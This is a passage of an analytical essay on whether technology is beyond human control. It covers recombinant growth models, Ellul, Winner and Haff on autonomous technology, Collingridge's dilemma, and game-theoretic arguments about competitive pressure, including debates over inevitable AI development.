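Youn and colleagues conclude that modern invention consists almost entirely of combining what already exists, but the data support a somewhat weaker conclusion. When a patent has two codes, an examiner has placed its novelty in two categories, but the inventor may not have joined two existing devices. The slowdown in new codes may also be partly an artefact. The patent office applies each new code retroactively to older patents, so some recent inventions may belong to categories it has yet to create. But this delay could hardly explain a slowdown that began around 1870.

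The patents also show that inventors use few of the possible combinations. The office had about 161,000 codes, which make some 13 billion pairs, but by 2011 it had granted only about eight million patents. Inventors have not tried most of the remaining pairs, and many would be worthless, like the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example. Established skills and markets also keep inventors working in familiar areas.

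The success rate a already accounts for useless combinations, but the explosion depends on this rate staying constant as the stock grows. If the success rate for pairs falls in proportion to 1/M, the M² in the equation becomes M, and growth is only exponential, like compound interest. If it falls in proportion to 1/M², the stock gains the same number of items each year. Nobody has measured a across technology as a whole, so the theory does not establish which of these cases is closest to the truth.

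The number of patents has grown exponentially, which is slower than the pairs-only equation predicts. Bellina and colleagues explain this by using the number of codes to measure time. Each new code multiplies the number of possible combinations by a roughly constant factor, and codes have increased at a steady pace, so patents have grown exponentially. This fits the data but doesn't explain why codes increase at a steady pace, which is now the more important question.

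### When needs change as well

Winters and Charbonneau address the gap that Arthur and Polak left by letting needs evolve. In their model, one string of 0s and 1s represents a society's technologies and another represents its needs, problems and goals. Longer strings stand for greater complexity. The technologies are more effective the more closely the two strings match, and effectiveness, E, runs from 0 to 1. It determines the resources, R, that the society produces in each generation:

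R = (length of the needs string × E) − (length of the technology string × (1 − E))

The first term is the benefit of solving problems, and the second is the resources spent maintaining technologies that don't solve them. If both strings have ten digits and E is 0.8, the society gains 8 and spends 2, leaving it with 6. If E is 0.4, it gains 4 and spends 6, so it has to draw on its reserves.

Each society used resources to try to change either string by adding, flipping or deleting a digit. The researchers varied how often the society adopted any change and how often it required a better match. Each society began with two-digit strings and a reserve of 100, and its development stopped permanently if it used up the reserve.

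About 98 per cent of the runs ended this way. Even under the most favourable settings, only 11.4 per cent lasted the full 10,000 generations. When societies adopted most changes at random, their technologies matched their needs less and less, and resources ran out. When selection on both strings was very strong, many societies remained stuck with short strings that already matched well. Open-ended growth was most likely when selection on technologies and needs was strong but there was enough randomness to keep disturbing them. Success then reinforced itself, since a society with more resources could try more changes.

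The 98 per cent figure depends on the range of settings the researchers chose, including many with very weak selection, and on their formula for the resources that inventions require, so it does not estimate how often real societies fail. The societies in the model also never trade or borrow from one another, although borrowing is one of the main ways real technologies spread. The more important result is qualitative. In the equation of the adjacent possible, finding and maintaining new items takes no resources. Once a society has to earn the resources for invention, sustained growth becomes hard to achieve, even though there are always more possible strings to try.

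### Rising research effort

The number of inventors also limits the pace of invention. Suppose a society has 10,000 technologies, which make about 50 million pairs. Its inventors can test a million pairs a year, and one in a thousand works, so they add 1,000 technologies a year. When the stock reaches 20,000, the adjacent possible has quadrupled to about 200 million pairs, but the inventors still test a million a year and add 1,000 technologies. The economist Martin Weitzman argued similarly in "Recombinant Growth" (1998) that growth is limited by the ability to develop potential ideas into usable ones. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding a limit on the number of inventors to their equation, but leave this for later work.

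"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence on this limit. They define research productivity as the growth rate that a given amount of research effort produces. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but they estimate that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For the whole US economy, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

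These findings count against any theory in which a larger stock of technologies makes growth accelerate by itself. They do not show that inventors produce fewer inventions, because Bloom and his co-authors measure percentage growth. Doubling the transistors on a modern chip means adding billions, whereas in the early 1970s it meant adding a few thousand. Steady percentage growth now takes more researchers than it used to. It could continue for a long time, but it will slow if the number of researchers stops rising.

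AI could relax this limit if it took over some of the work of proposing and testing combinations. In "Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D" (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson studied research on two computer-vision tasks and found that it relied more on capital, such as computing power, than traditional research does. They argue that research of this kind could speed up economic growth, because firms can accumulate capital faster than they can train scientists. This is a projection from one area of computer science. New drugs would still need trials and new bridges would still need sites, so the bottleneck may move from finding ideas to trying them out.

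### Lost skills in Tasmania

The equation treats loss as a constant fraction, but how much a society loses may depend on how many people can pass on skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued this in "Demography and Cultural Evolution" (2004), using the case of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites, but the islanders had stopped making them thousands of years before Europeans arrived. They had also stopped eating most kinds of fish and had a much smaller range of tools than mainlanders.

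In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but copies vary, and occasionally a learner surpasses the model. A larger population has more chances of such a success. Average skill changes in each generation by:

−A + B × (0.577 + ln N)

Here A is how far a typical copy falls short, B is how widely copies vary, N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. A skill that is hard to learn has a high A compared with B. To keep a skill from declining, a population needs about 620 learners if A is seven times B, and about 4,550 if A is nine times B. An isolated population of 4,000 would therefore keep improving at the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, without anyone becoming less intelligent or less willing to learn.

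The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment. He argued that the Tasmanians' technology was adequate for their circumstances and that its simplicity was not a sign that learning had failed. "Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity" (Krist Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) questioned both the evidence for population effects and the models' assumptions about how people learn. However, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Ten societies are a small sample, and researchers cannot use one island's history to separate the effect of isolation from the effects of changes in climate, diet and preference.

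Researchers dispute why Tasmanians stopped making bone tools much more than whether they did. If Henrich is right, a society can lose technologies it would have liked to keep, whereas if Read is right, people can give up a technology because it no longer suits them, which is directed selection. Either way, a society's stock of technologies can shrink and stay smaller for thousands of years. This means that the growth of technology depends on how many people there are and how well they are connected. It does not refute open-endedness for humanity as a whole, because people elsewhere kept inventing.

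### More possibilities and more choice

Even if the number of possible technologies grows without limit, people do not necessarily have more choice. M is the number of kinds of things that exist. A person's choices depend on what they can afford, learn about and use, and on whether they can realistically refuse.

New technologies can remove old ones from use. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, the number of circuits ever invented could only rise, but the number in active use sometimes fell, because one better circuit could make several others obsolete. Steel and colleagues mention that the car led to the decline of carriages, buggies and harness shops. Commuters can choose from many more models of vehicle than in 1890, but they have lost one way of travelling. Horses are still available, and someone may still prefer to travel to work by horse, but most towns no longer have the stables, farriers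 and water troughs that made this practical.

Koppl and colleagues assume that a new good generally survives only if people value it more than whatever it displaces. This fairly describes many purchases, but it concerns total value. A harness maker who loses his livelihood to cars is worse off even if their buyers gain more than he loses, and nobody needs his consent.

Needs can also change to suit the available technologies. In Winters and Charbonneau's model, a society can improve the match between its needs and its technologies by changing either, and the formula counts both changes equally. But they are very different for the people concerned. A railway built because a town's residents want to reach the coast satisfies a wish they already had. If residents come to want cars because the shops have moved to the ring road, needs and technology also match well, but the technology helped to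 produce the need.

More possibilities can also widen choice. A society that can generate electricity only from coal must burn coal or do without, while one that also has wind turbines and reactors can reject any of the three and still have power. Such alternatives appear as the adjacent possible grows, but whether anyone can act on them depends on who makes the decision and what they would lose by refusing a technology.

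## What it would mean for technology to be beyond human control

Control is the ability to bring about, prevent, delay or redirect an outcome on purpose. A country that has coal, wind and nuclear power can reject one of them only if somebody can make that decision and carry it out. People can have this ability without using it, as a passenger beside the emergency brake can stop a train even if she never pulls it. They can also affect an outcome without controlling it, as when a camper accidentally drops a match and burns down a forest. Control comes in degrees, so if people can nudge technology, as Edward Lee grants, they have some control over it.

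Whether something is beyond human control also depends on who is supposed to control it. In 1966, a Swedish driver who preferred the right-hand side of the road could not safely switch to it alone, but the Swedish state moved the whole country's traffic from left to right on 3 September 1967. Some outcomes are beyond the control of any single state. Each country could vaccinate its own people against smallpox, but the disease could return from abroad until health workers had eliminated it everywhere, as they did in the 1970s. Humanity has no government, so it can act together only when enough states and other groups agree to.

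### Language, traffic and markets

A writer who says that technology is out of control may mean that nobody controls it, that nobody could control it, or that it controls people. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Nobody controls most changes in language. English speakers gave up "thou" in everyday speech over several generations without anyone deciding that they should. But people can sometimes change a language on purpose. In 1928 the Turkish government replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet, and it later promoted Turkish substitutes for many Arabic and Persian words. It would probably have found pronunciation much harder to change. Language also limits what people can do, since a speaker who wants others to understand her must use words they know. But a language has no purposes, so it cannot control her the way a government can.

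A traffic jam can form even when every driver is trying to avoid one. For "Traffic jams without bottlenecks" (2008), the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 drivers to follow one another around a 230-metre circular track at a steady 30 kilometres an hour. Small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop, and the jam moved backwards around the track. None of the drivers controlled the flow, but a city government can control much of it. When Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the centre in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. A driver in a jam is held up by other drivers who don't intend to delay her, though she may feel that the traffic is controlling her.

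In a financial market, buyers and sellers together produce a price that none of them chose. Whether anyone can control the market depends on which outcome they want to control. The New York Stock Exchange closed for about four months at the start of the First World War, so its governors could prevent trading there. But on 16 September 1992, the British government raised interest rates and spent billions of pounds and still failed to keep the pound above the minimum value it had agreed with other European states. Some of the traders who sold pounds that day did so to profit when the value fell, so when people say, as they often do, that "the market" forced the government to give up, they are partly talking about people with aims of their own.

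People can control parts of a language, a road network or a market even though nobody controls the whole. The absence of a controller is therefore weak evidence that control is impossible. Anyone who claims that nobody could control a technology needs to specify which outcome is beyond control, who would have to act to change it, and why they would fail. People who say that technology controls us usually mean that it constrains us by making some choices difficult or impossible. Such constraints can be severe even if nobody intended them.

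### Ellul, Winner and Hughes

The thesis of autonomous technology is that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people want. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, applied it to what he called technique, which includes more than machines. P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes his definition of technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. Bookkeeping and military drill are therefore techniques, just as steam engineering is. According to *Ellul and Technique*, he thought these methods were so closely linked that changing any one of them affects the whole.

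His argument that people have lost control depends heavily on what he called the automatism of technical choice. Once calculation has identified the most efficient method, he argued, people no more choose it than they choose whether four is greater than three. But somebody must first choose how to measure efficiency, because methods, unlike numbers, can be ranked differently depending on the measure. A cheap hammer that breaks every year is the more efficient purchase for a carpenter who counts only this year's spending, while a durable one is more efficient over a lifetime.

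Ellul also held that technique augments itself through countless small improvements, and that its progress within a given civilisation is irreversible. The Tasmanians' loss of bone tools is a counterexample to irreversibility as a general claim, although Ellul was mainly concerned with modern industrial societies. He was less fatalistic than his reputation suggests. In the foreword to the 1964 American edition, he wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people recognised the threat and resolved to change course. This is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody could control technology, and it makes his book more a warning than a proof of that view.

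The political theorist Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines how people become dependent on systems they set up themselves. According to The Society Pages, Winner used the term "technological drift" for how people gradually commit to these systems without realising how hard it will be to withdraw. Each system also requires others. A household that buys an electric cooker depends on a power station, its fuel, and the mines or pipelines that supply the fuel, but probably considered none of these when it chose the cooker.

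He also used the term "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio describes as the process by which people adjust their ends to match the means available. For instance, a school that buys a machine for marking multiple-choice papers may come to teach mainly what such papers can test. The claim that technology controls people is most plausible when it refers to reverse adaptation, because this affects what people want as well as what they can get. Even so, the machine does not intend the change, and a head teacher who notices it can bring back essays.

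Under the historian Thomas Hughes's theory of technological momentum, people can shape a young technology fairly freely, but a mature one increasingly shapes society because factories, careers and investments depend on it. His 1969 article followed the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, the firm BASF developed high-pressure methods for making ammonia. After the war it had engineers and equipment suited to this kind of chemistry, and it used them to make petrol from coal. When cheap oil made the process unprofitable, IG Farben, which BASF had merged into, kept it going and in 1933 accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. In this case momentum made stopping much more expensive, but the managers could still have stopped if they had accepted a heavy loss.

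### Haff's six rules

The Earth scientist Peter Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, tried to give the thesis of autonomous technology a physical basis. He calls the worldwide network of people and artefacts the "technosphere" and compares it to the atmosphere and the biosphere. He proposes six rules for how it relates to its human parts:

- Inaccessibility: large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence individual people. An electricity company, for instance, reaches a customer through a bill or an engineer.
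- Impotence: most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
- Control: a person cannot control a technological system that has a larger number of behaviours than the person has.
- Reciprocity: a person can interact directly only with systems of roughly human size.
- Performance: most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running, such as holding a job or paying taxes.
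- Provision: the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and function.

Haff acknowledges that the rules overlap and are less exact than the laws of physics. He concludes from these rules that people are subordinate parts of a system they do not control and cannot escape, although they can influence it.

The rule of impotence cannot support this conclusion by itself, because a whole may depend on its parts even when each part has very little influence. Suppose 100,000 households draw equally on a reservoir. If one household cuts its use by a fifth, total demand falls by 0.0002 per cent. If every household does so, demand falls by a fifth. The households together therefore determine how much water leaves the reservoir. They do need some way of acting together, such as a hosepipe ban, and arranging one may be difficult, but that difficulty comes from their institutions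 rather than from how little water each household uses.

Haff allows for exceptions. He mentions Gandhi and Mandela as people who changed large systems they opposed, and he notes that when many parts of a system are tightly connected, the effects of a small event can spread through the whole. In 2003, for example, power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree and started a blackout that affected 50 million people.

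The rule of control gives his conclusion more support. It comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who argued that a controller needs at least as many effective responses as there are disturbances. A captain can control a naval ship because its designers deliberately simplified what he has to manage. Nobody designed the technosphere, so it has no equivalent of a ship's bridge. This is a good reason to doubt that any one person could control all technology, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people could control particular outcomes. The air in a room can be in an enormous number of states, but a thermostat that can only switch a heater on and off keeps the temperature fairly steady. Likewise, a government can remove lead from petrol without regulating everything else that refineries do.

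In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) counts governments, political parties and legal treatises among the technosphere's contents. This makes the technosphere's independence from human control hard to test, because no successful act of control could count against the theory. If a parliament banned a technology, Haff could describe the ban as the technosphere regulating itself. His 2014 paper suggests that people's responses to climate change might be the start of such self-limiting behaviour.

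The 2023 account says people should abandon the idea of control, but it also proposes a bargain in which people support rising energy use and the technosphere directs more of the energy to medicine or carbon capture. If people could get energy redirected in this way, they would have some control. Haff says the technosphere's purpose is survival, but that this implies neither consciousness nor intention, so it is unclear how the technosphere could accept a bargain unless people in governments and firms accepted it.

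The historian of science Jürgen Renn, in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*, agrees that the technosphere organises itself and that most people find large systems hard to influence. But he points out that its structures can change gradually or break down, and he believes that people can shape it if they understand its dynamics better. The possibility of change does not show that anyone can direct it, since a system can break down without anyone wanting it to. Still, his argument removes one reason for fatalism, because a system that maintains itself today may not do so indefinitely.

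### Collingridge's dilemma

Even people who can control a technology may not know in time that they should. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

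Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In the 1900s, when Britain had fewer than 100,000 cars, a royal commission considered the dust they raised from untarred roads to be their most serious problem. Road builders largely solved that problem with tar. Parliament could have restricted cars while there were so few without disrupting many people's lives, but the commissioners could not have known how many people would eventually drive, how far towns would spread as a result, or that nearly 8,000 people would die on British roads in 1966.

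By the 1960s the effects of mass car use were obvious, but millions of people had chosen homes and jobs on the assumption that they could drive. Shops and employers had moved to places that were hard to reach any other way, so removing cars would have meant rebuilding much of the country. Governments could still make driving safer. Britain introduced a legal alcohol limit for drivers in 1967 and compulsory front seat belts in 1983. By 2010 road deaths had fallen below 2,000 a year despite much heavier traffic, partly because of such laws and partly because of better cars, roads and medical care. Governments were therefore able to reduce deaths even after cars had become widespread, but reducing dependence on cars has been much harder.

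Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out badly. A city can reroute a bus within weeks, while moving a motorway takes years. This is sensible advice, but the flexible option may be less useful. A bus in ordinary traffic, for example, is slower than a train on its own track.

Ignorance is not always the main obstacle to controlling a technology early. In the 1920s American doctors warned that adding lead to petrol could poison the public, but manufacturers went on selling leaded petrol for decades. People knew enough to act sooner, so an explanation of the delay has to consider who made the decisions and who profited from them.

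### The people who decide

The main criticism of autonomous technology is that it hides these decision-makers. A statement such as "technology eliminated the jobs" mentions no manager or owner. Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) accuses Haff of treating labour as a natural metabolic process and of concealing violence and politics. His 2014 paper, for example, says that the sick and the homeless are "broken parts" from the technosphere's point of view. A reader who accepts this description may never ask about rents, wages or housing policy. Renn similarly warns against "subject swapping", or attributing agency to a larger power such as Fate or Nature.

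Claims that technology controls people can be ambiguous because the meaning of "technology" has expanded. Winner notes that Webster's dictionary of 1909 defined it as the science of the industrial arts, whereas by the 1970s people also used it for organisations and methods. If a firm counts as technology, "technology controls workers" may only mean that employers control workers.

technosphere.blog's *Why we can regain agency and how* (2019) argues that many Earth system scientists exaggerate how far the technosphere forms a single system. It accepts that systemic forces exist but thinks that political reform could give people more control, for example by adding a branch of government to represent future generations. Whether such a branch would have enough power to resist those forces is a separate question.

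Even if people make all the decisions about technology, they may not control the result. Zimmerman (2026), a venture investor writing in Palladium Magazine, argues that people determine which technologies exist because their energy and ingenuity go into developing them. But the drivers on Sugiyama's track also made every decision, and they still produced a jam that none of them wanted. Winner had already mocked writers who list a technology's effects and then announce that it is up to mankind to decide, without explaining how mankind would do so.

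The best reply to the criticism is that the people who decide may be replaceable. Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* points out that when part of a power grid fails, people and machines immediately work to restore it, "as if it were autonomous". Companies employ the repair crews, so particular people are responsible for the work. But if one engineer resigns, another restores the power. Winner had a similar idea when he proposed asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?". In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he asks whether certain conditions govern an advanced technological society regardless of the character of the people who appear to hold power.

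How much this reply explains depends on how replaceable the decision-makers are. Suppose the head of a supermarket chain refuses to install self-service tills, and the owners dismiss her. If nine of her ten possible successors would install the tills, her refusal will probably only delay them, but if only five would, the choice of successor matters a great deal. Even when anyone in the post would do the same, the person who does it is still responsible, just as a looter is responsible for taking goods that somebody else would have taken.

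The owners who dismissed her also made a decision, and a legislature could change the rules for every supermarket at once. For the outcome to be beyond human control, these people would have to be replaceable as well, or unable to act together. There would also have to be a reason their successors kept making the same choice. Writers most often cite competitive pressure, in which an actor who declines a technology loses out to rivals who adopt it.

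## The argument that competition forces technology forward

A supermarket chain that refuses self-service tills may lose customers to rivals with lower costs. Several writers apply the same reasoning to armies and whole countries, and conclude that some technologies will spread even if hardly anyone wants them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some technologies give those who adopt them a decisive advantage.
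2. Actors who decline such a technology lose ground to those who adopt it.
3. No authority can bind all the actors who could adopt it.
4. Such technologies therefore spread, whatever most people want.

Unlike Ellul's account of technique, this argument does not require technology to have any logic of its own. But its conclusion applies only to technologies that satisfy the first premise, and probably most do not. The design of a country's cornets, for example, has never caused it to fall to its neighbours.

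### From Dafoe to Mechanize

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, set out a version of this argument in 2015 that he called military-economic adaptationism. He argues that people can organise a society in many ways, but every society needs resources and must eventually withstand armed neighbours. Societies that use more effective technology tend to take resources from the others or frighten them into copying. The historian Lynn White had written that a new device merely opens a door and compels nobody to enter. Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His main example is Japan, where rulers restricted firearms for about two centuries but the government industrialised rapidly after American steam warships arrived in 1853.

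Dafoe argues that the strength of this claim depends on scale. He compares historians to people studying water, who see wind and thrown stones make ripples when they look closely, but notice that the tide follows the Moon when they watch a whole coast. Similarly, individual choices may explain most of what happens in one workshop over ten years, while competition may explain more of what happens to a continent over three centuries. The mechanism also depends on how intense competition is. Japan could ignore foreign weapons for so long partly because the sea made it hard to invade. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined a lot in modern times.

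In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This claim does not depend on rivalry. Funding decisions can bring one capability forward and delay another, but as general knowledge and instruments improve, even a neglected technology becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. Genome sequencing shows how far costs can fall. The first human genome took a publicly funded project thirteen years and nearly three billion dollars, whereas a laboratory can now sequence one for less than a thousand dollars.

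The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was more concerned with what competition destroys. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), named after a god to whom people were said to sacrifice children, he imagined a thousand fish farms sharing a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his off earns $999, while the others earn $699 and have a reason to copy him.

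Alexander thinks many competitions work this way. Those who sacrifice something valuable for an advantage do better, the rest copy them or fail, and everyone ends up worse off. He argues that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have restrained such contests, and that technology weakens some of these restraints. Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future shaped mainly by competition. But a government could fine the fish farmers for polluting, so Alexander's argument is most worrying where nobody can impose such penalties, as in competition between states.

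The boldest version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that whatever people choose now, they will end up with much the same technologies, developed in much the same sequence and manner. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention, as when Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. They also point to similarities between Aztec and Spanish civilisation after more than 10,000 years apart. This evidence concerns invention, and for adoption they rely on competition. Their claim about adoption is narrower: nobody can prevent technologies that offer quick and overwhelming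 economic or military advantages.

### A game with two players

A simple game shows how two countries can end up with a technology that both would rather do without. Each must decide whether to develop a new weapon without knowing what the other will do. Each cell of the table lists country A's payoff first and country B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
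| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A develops | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and 4 by developing. If B develops, A gets 1 by refraining and 2 by developing. A therefore does better by developing, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both develop and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both refrained. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to refrain does not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

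If the weapon instead endangers its maker, a lone developer gets only 2.5. When B refrains, A then does better to refrain too, because joint restraint gives it 3. Joint restraint is stable, meaning that neither country gains by abandoning it alone. But joint development is stable too, because if B develops, A still gets 2 by developing and only 1 by refraining.

A's best choice now depends on how far it trusts B. Let p be the probability that B refrains. A's expected payoffs are:

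- Refraining: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- Developing: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Refraining has the higher expected payoff only when p is more than two thirds. A country that is 60 per cent sure that its rival will refrain would therefore build the weapon, even though it would refrain if it were certain. Inspections could prevent this by making each side more confident that the other will refrain. In the original game, inspections would achieve nothing without a penalty for developing the weapon, because A would want to develop it even if it were certain that B would refrain.

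Both countries must also recognise the danger. If B still believes that a lone developer gets 4, B will develop the technology regardless of what A does, and if A knows this, it will develop it too. One government that dismisses the danger can therefore start a race, even if the other government fully understands the danger.

The second game also assumes that joint development is no more dangerous than before. If the weapon also reduced each developer's payoff by 1.5 when both countries developed it, each would get only 0.5. A country that refrained while its rival developed the weapon would get 1, so each would refrain whatever the other did. How strongly competition pushes towards a dangerous technology thus depends on how much of the danger falls on its makers and whether they believe the danger is real.

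If the game is repeated, restraint can be stable even with the original payoffs. Suppose each country refrains until the other develops, and then develops in every later round. A country that develops first gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each round that follows. If there is always at least an even chance of another round, it can expect at least one more on average, so its expected losses at least cancel the gain. This reasoning fails if the first developer's advantage is decisive enough to disarm or conquer the other country, because then there are no later rounds in which to retaliate.

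### Which advantages are decisive

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can easily restrain a technology when they have a cheap substitute. A country without nuclear power, for example, can burn coal or gas. They consider nuclear weapons a better test of restraint, because no conventional weapon is nearly as powerful. They also discount the absence of human cloning as evidence, because cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

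These distinctions are reasonable, but they make the theory easier to protect from evidence. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago complains that the essay's claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up was never decisive. Drago has a commercial interest in the question, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users. His complaint is fair unless the defenders estimate a technology's advantage before anyone knows whether restraint has succeeded. Nuclear weapons would surely have been judged decisive in 1945, yet only nine states have them today, and some others rely on an ally's weapons. Even a decisive technology may therefore spread only among a few rivals.

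Drago also disputes the usual explanation that ancient Mexico had no carts because it had no draught animals. People there could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded them with packs. He concludes that societies either have some choice about technology or do not always find the best one. This counts against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. It is weaker evidence against the argument from competition, because competition can spread a technology only after somebody has adopted it, and no rival had gained an advantage by using carts before the Spanish arrived.

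His example of renewable energy is more damaging. Solar power was once far more expensive than coal, but governments and early buyers paid for it anyway. As manufacturers made more panels, they learned to make them more cheaply, and solar power can now compete with fossil fuels on price. People who were worried about the climate were able to change which technology had the advantage because solar electricity does the same job as electricity from coal. A government that wants an alternative to nuclear weapons has no equally close substitute to subsidise.

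### How much ground an actor loses

The second premise also depends on how much faster adopters grow. If two countries start with economies of the same size, and one grows at 2 per cent a year while the other adopts a new technology and grows at 3 per cent, the second economy will be about 63 per cent larger after fifty years. People in the first country might accept being poorer to keep a way of life they prefer, and they could still afford hospitals and an army. If the second economy grew at 10 per cent instead, it would be about 44 times as large, and the first country's independence might depend on the second country's goodwill. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to produce something like the larger gap. If it produced only the smaller one, a country could still abstain, but it would give up a lot of income.

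Economic pressure changed Britain's electricity supply slowly. Dafoe cites Thomas Hughes, who argued that small local power stations suited British ideas of democracy better than a national system. Britain eventually built a national grid when local supply became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament ordered the grid in 1926, when the country was at peace. The case is therefore better evidence of economic pressure than of military pressure.

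Actors often respond to competition before they lose anything. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection" and gives the example of aircraft engineers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they do not have to learn from crashes. A government can likewise imagine losing a war and modernise its army in advance. Including such cases lets competition explain more decisions, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because a historian could attribute the same decision to fear of a rival or, as Dafoe acknowledges, to an ideology of military greatness.

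Competitive pressure depends partly on what people believe about their rivals, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. This belief in a "missile gap" strengthened the case for building more American missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a small number and that the United States was ahead. Better information about rivals can sometimes reduce the pressure.

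A society that abstains from a technology can lose ground to its rivals, but adopting it can be dangerous too. In his thesis, Dafoe placed environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a society that defeats all its neighbours may still exhaust its land and not last long.

### Whether anyone can bind all the actors

Barnett and colleagues cite three historical failures as evidence that controlling technology does not work. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the software spread over the internet. In each case, authorities tried to control people who wanted the technology and could get it elsewhere. The British government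 wanted to keep the benefits of machinery at home, not to do without it. These cases show that one government often cannot contain a useful technology, but they are weaker evidence that an agreement among all the states able to develop it would fail.

Such an agreement is harder to keep when there are more parties. Suppose each actor has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With five actors, the chance that at least one breaks it that year is about 5 per cent. With a hundred, it is about 63 per cent. If development becomes easier every year, as Bostrom suggests of neglected technologies, more actors will be able to attempt it. An authority strong enough to restrain five governments today may fail once any university laboratory can do the same work.

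The AI researcher Jan Kulveit criticises the Mechanize essay for ignoring that humanity's capacity to act together can grow. He accepts that humanity is not yet a very coordinated agent, but he sees a trend towards civilisation acting more intentionally, and argues that an intentional civilisation could choose among the available technologies. This is a good objection to the claim that control is impossible in principle. It is less reassuring about any particular race, because institutions take time to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, twelve years after the first nuclear explosion, when three states already had nuclear weapons.

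### The bicycle and the meaning of advantage

The argument also assumes that people can agree on what counts as an advantage. In "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts" (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that the same artefact can succeed for one social group and fail for another because the groups see it differently. Their approach, the social construction of technology, became a leading alternative to technological determinism.

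Pinch and Bijker's best-known case is the bicycle. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s was fast, but a rider could easily fly over the handlebars. Many young men liked it for sport and for showing off, and the risk was part of the appeal. Older men often considered it too dangerous, and women in long skirts could hardly ride it at all. These groups would have disagreed about whether it was better than a low-wheeled machine. Pinch and Bijker rejected the idea that the modern bicycle won simply because it was the best design, since groups first had to settle what a bicycle was for.

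The air-filled tyre complicates the case. John Boyd Dunlop introduced his in 1888 to reduce vibration, which many racing cyclists did not consider a problem. Some people thought the fat tyres looked ridiculous. But riders who used them started winning races, and racing cyclists soon wanted them for speed. Pinch and Bijker treat this as a change in what the tyre meant, from a remedy for vibration to a way of going faster.

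Defenders of the competition argument can use the same episode, because the cyclists stopped arguing about the tyre once races gave them a common measure they could not ignore. War and trade may have the same effect on a larger scale, as when an officer who loves cavalry has to face machine guns. Dafoe thinks sociologists often miss this because they study inventors and users closely over short periods, when battles are rare and people's ideas are much easier to see.

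However, race results matter only to people who care about winning. A cyclist who wanted a comfortable ride to church could ignore them, and other people's air-filled tyres would have done her no harm. The reply therefore works best for technologies that let their users impose losses on people with different values, such as weapons or much cheaper ways of producing goods. For other technologies, Pinch and Bijker are right that what counts as an advantage depends on what people want.

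### Arrival, timing and form

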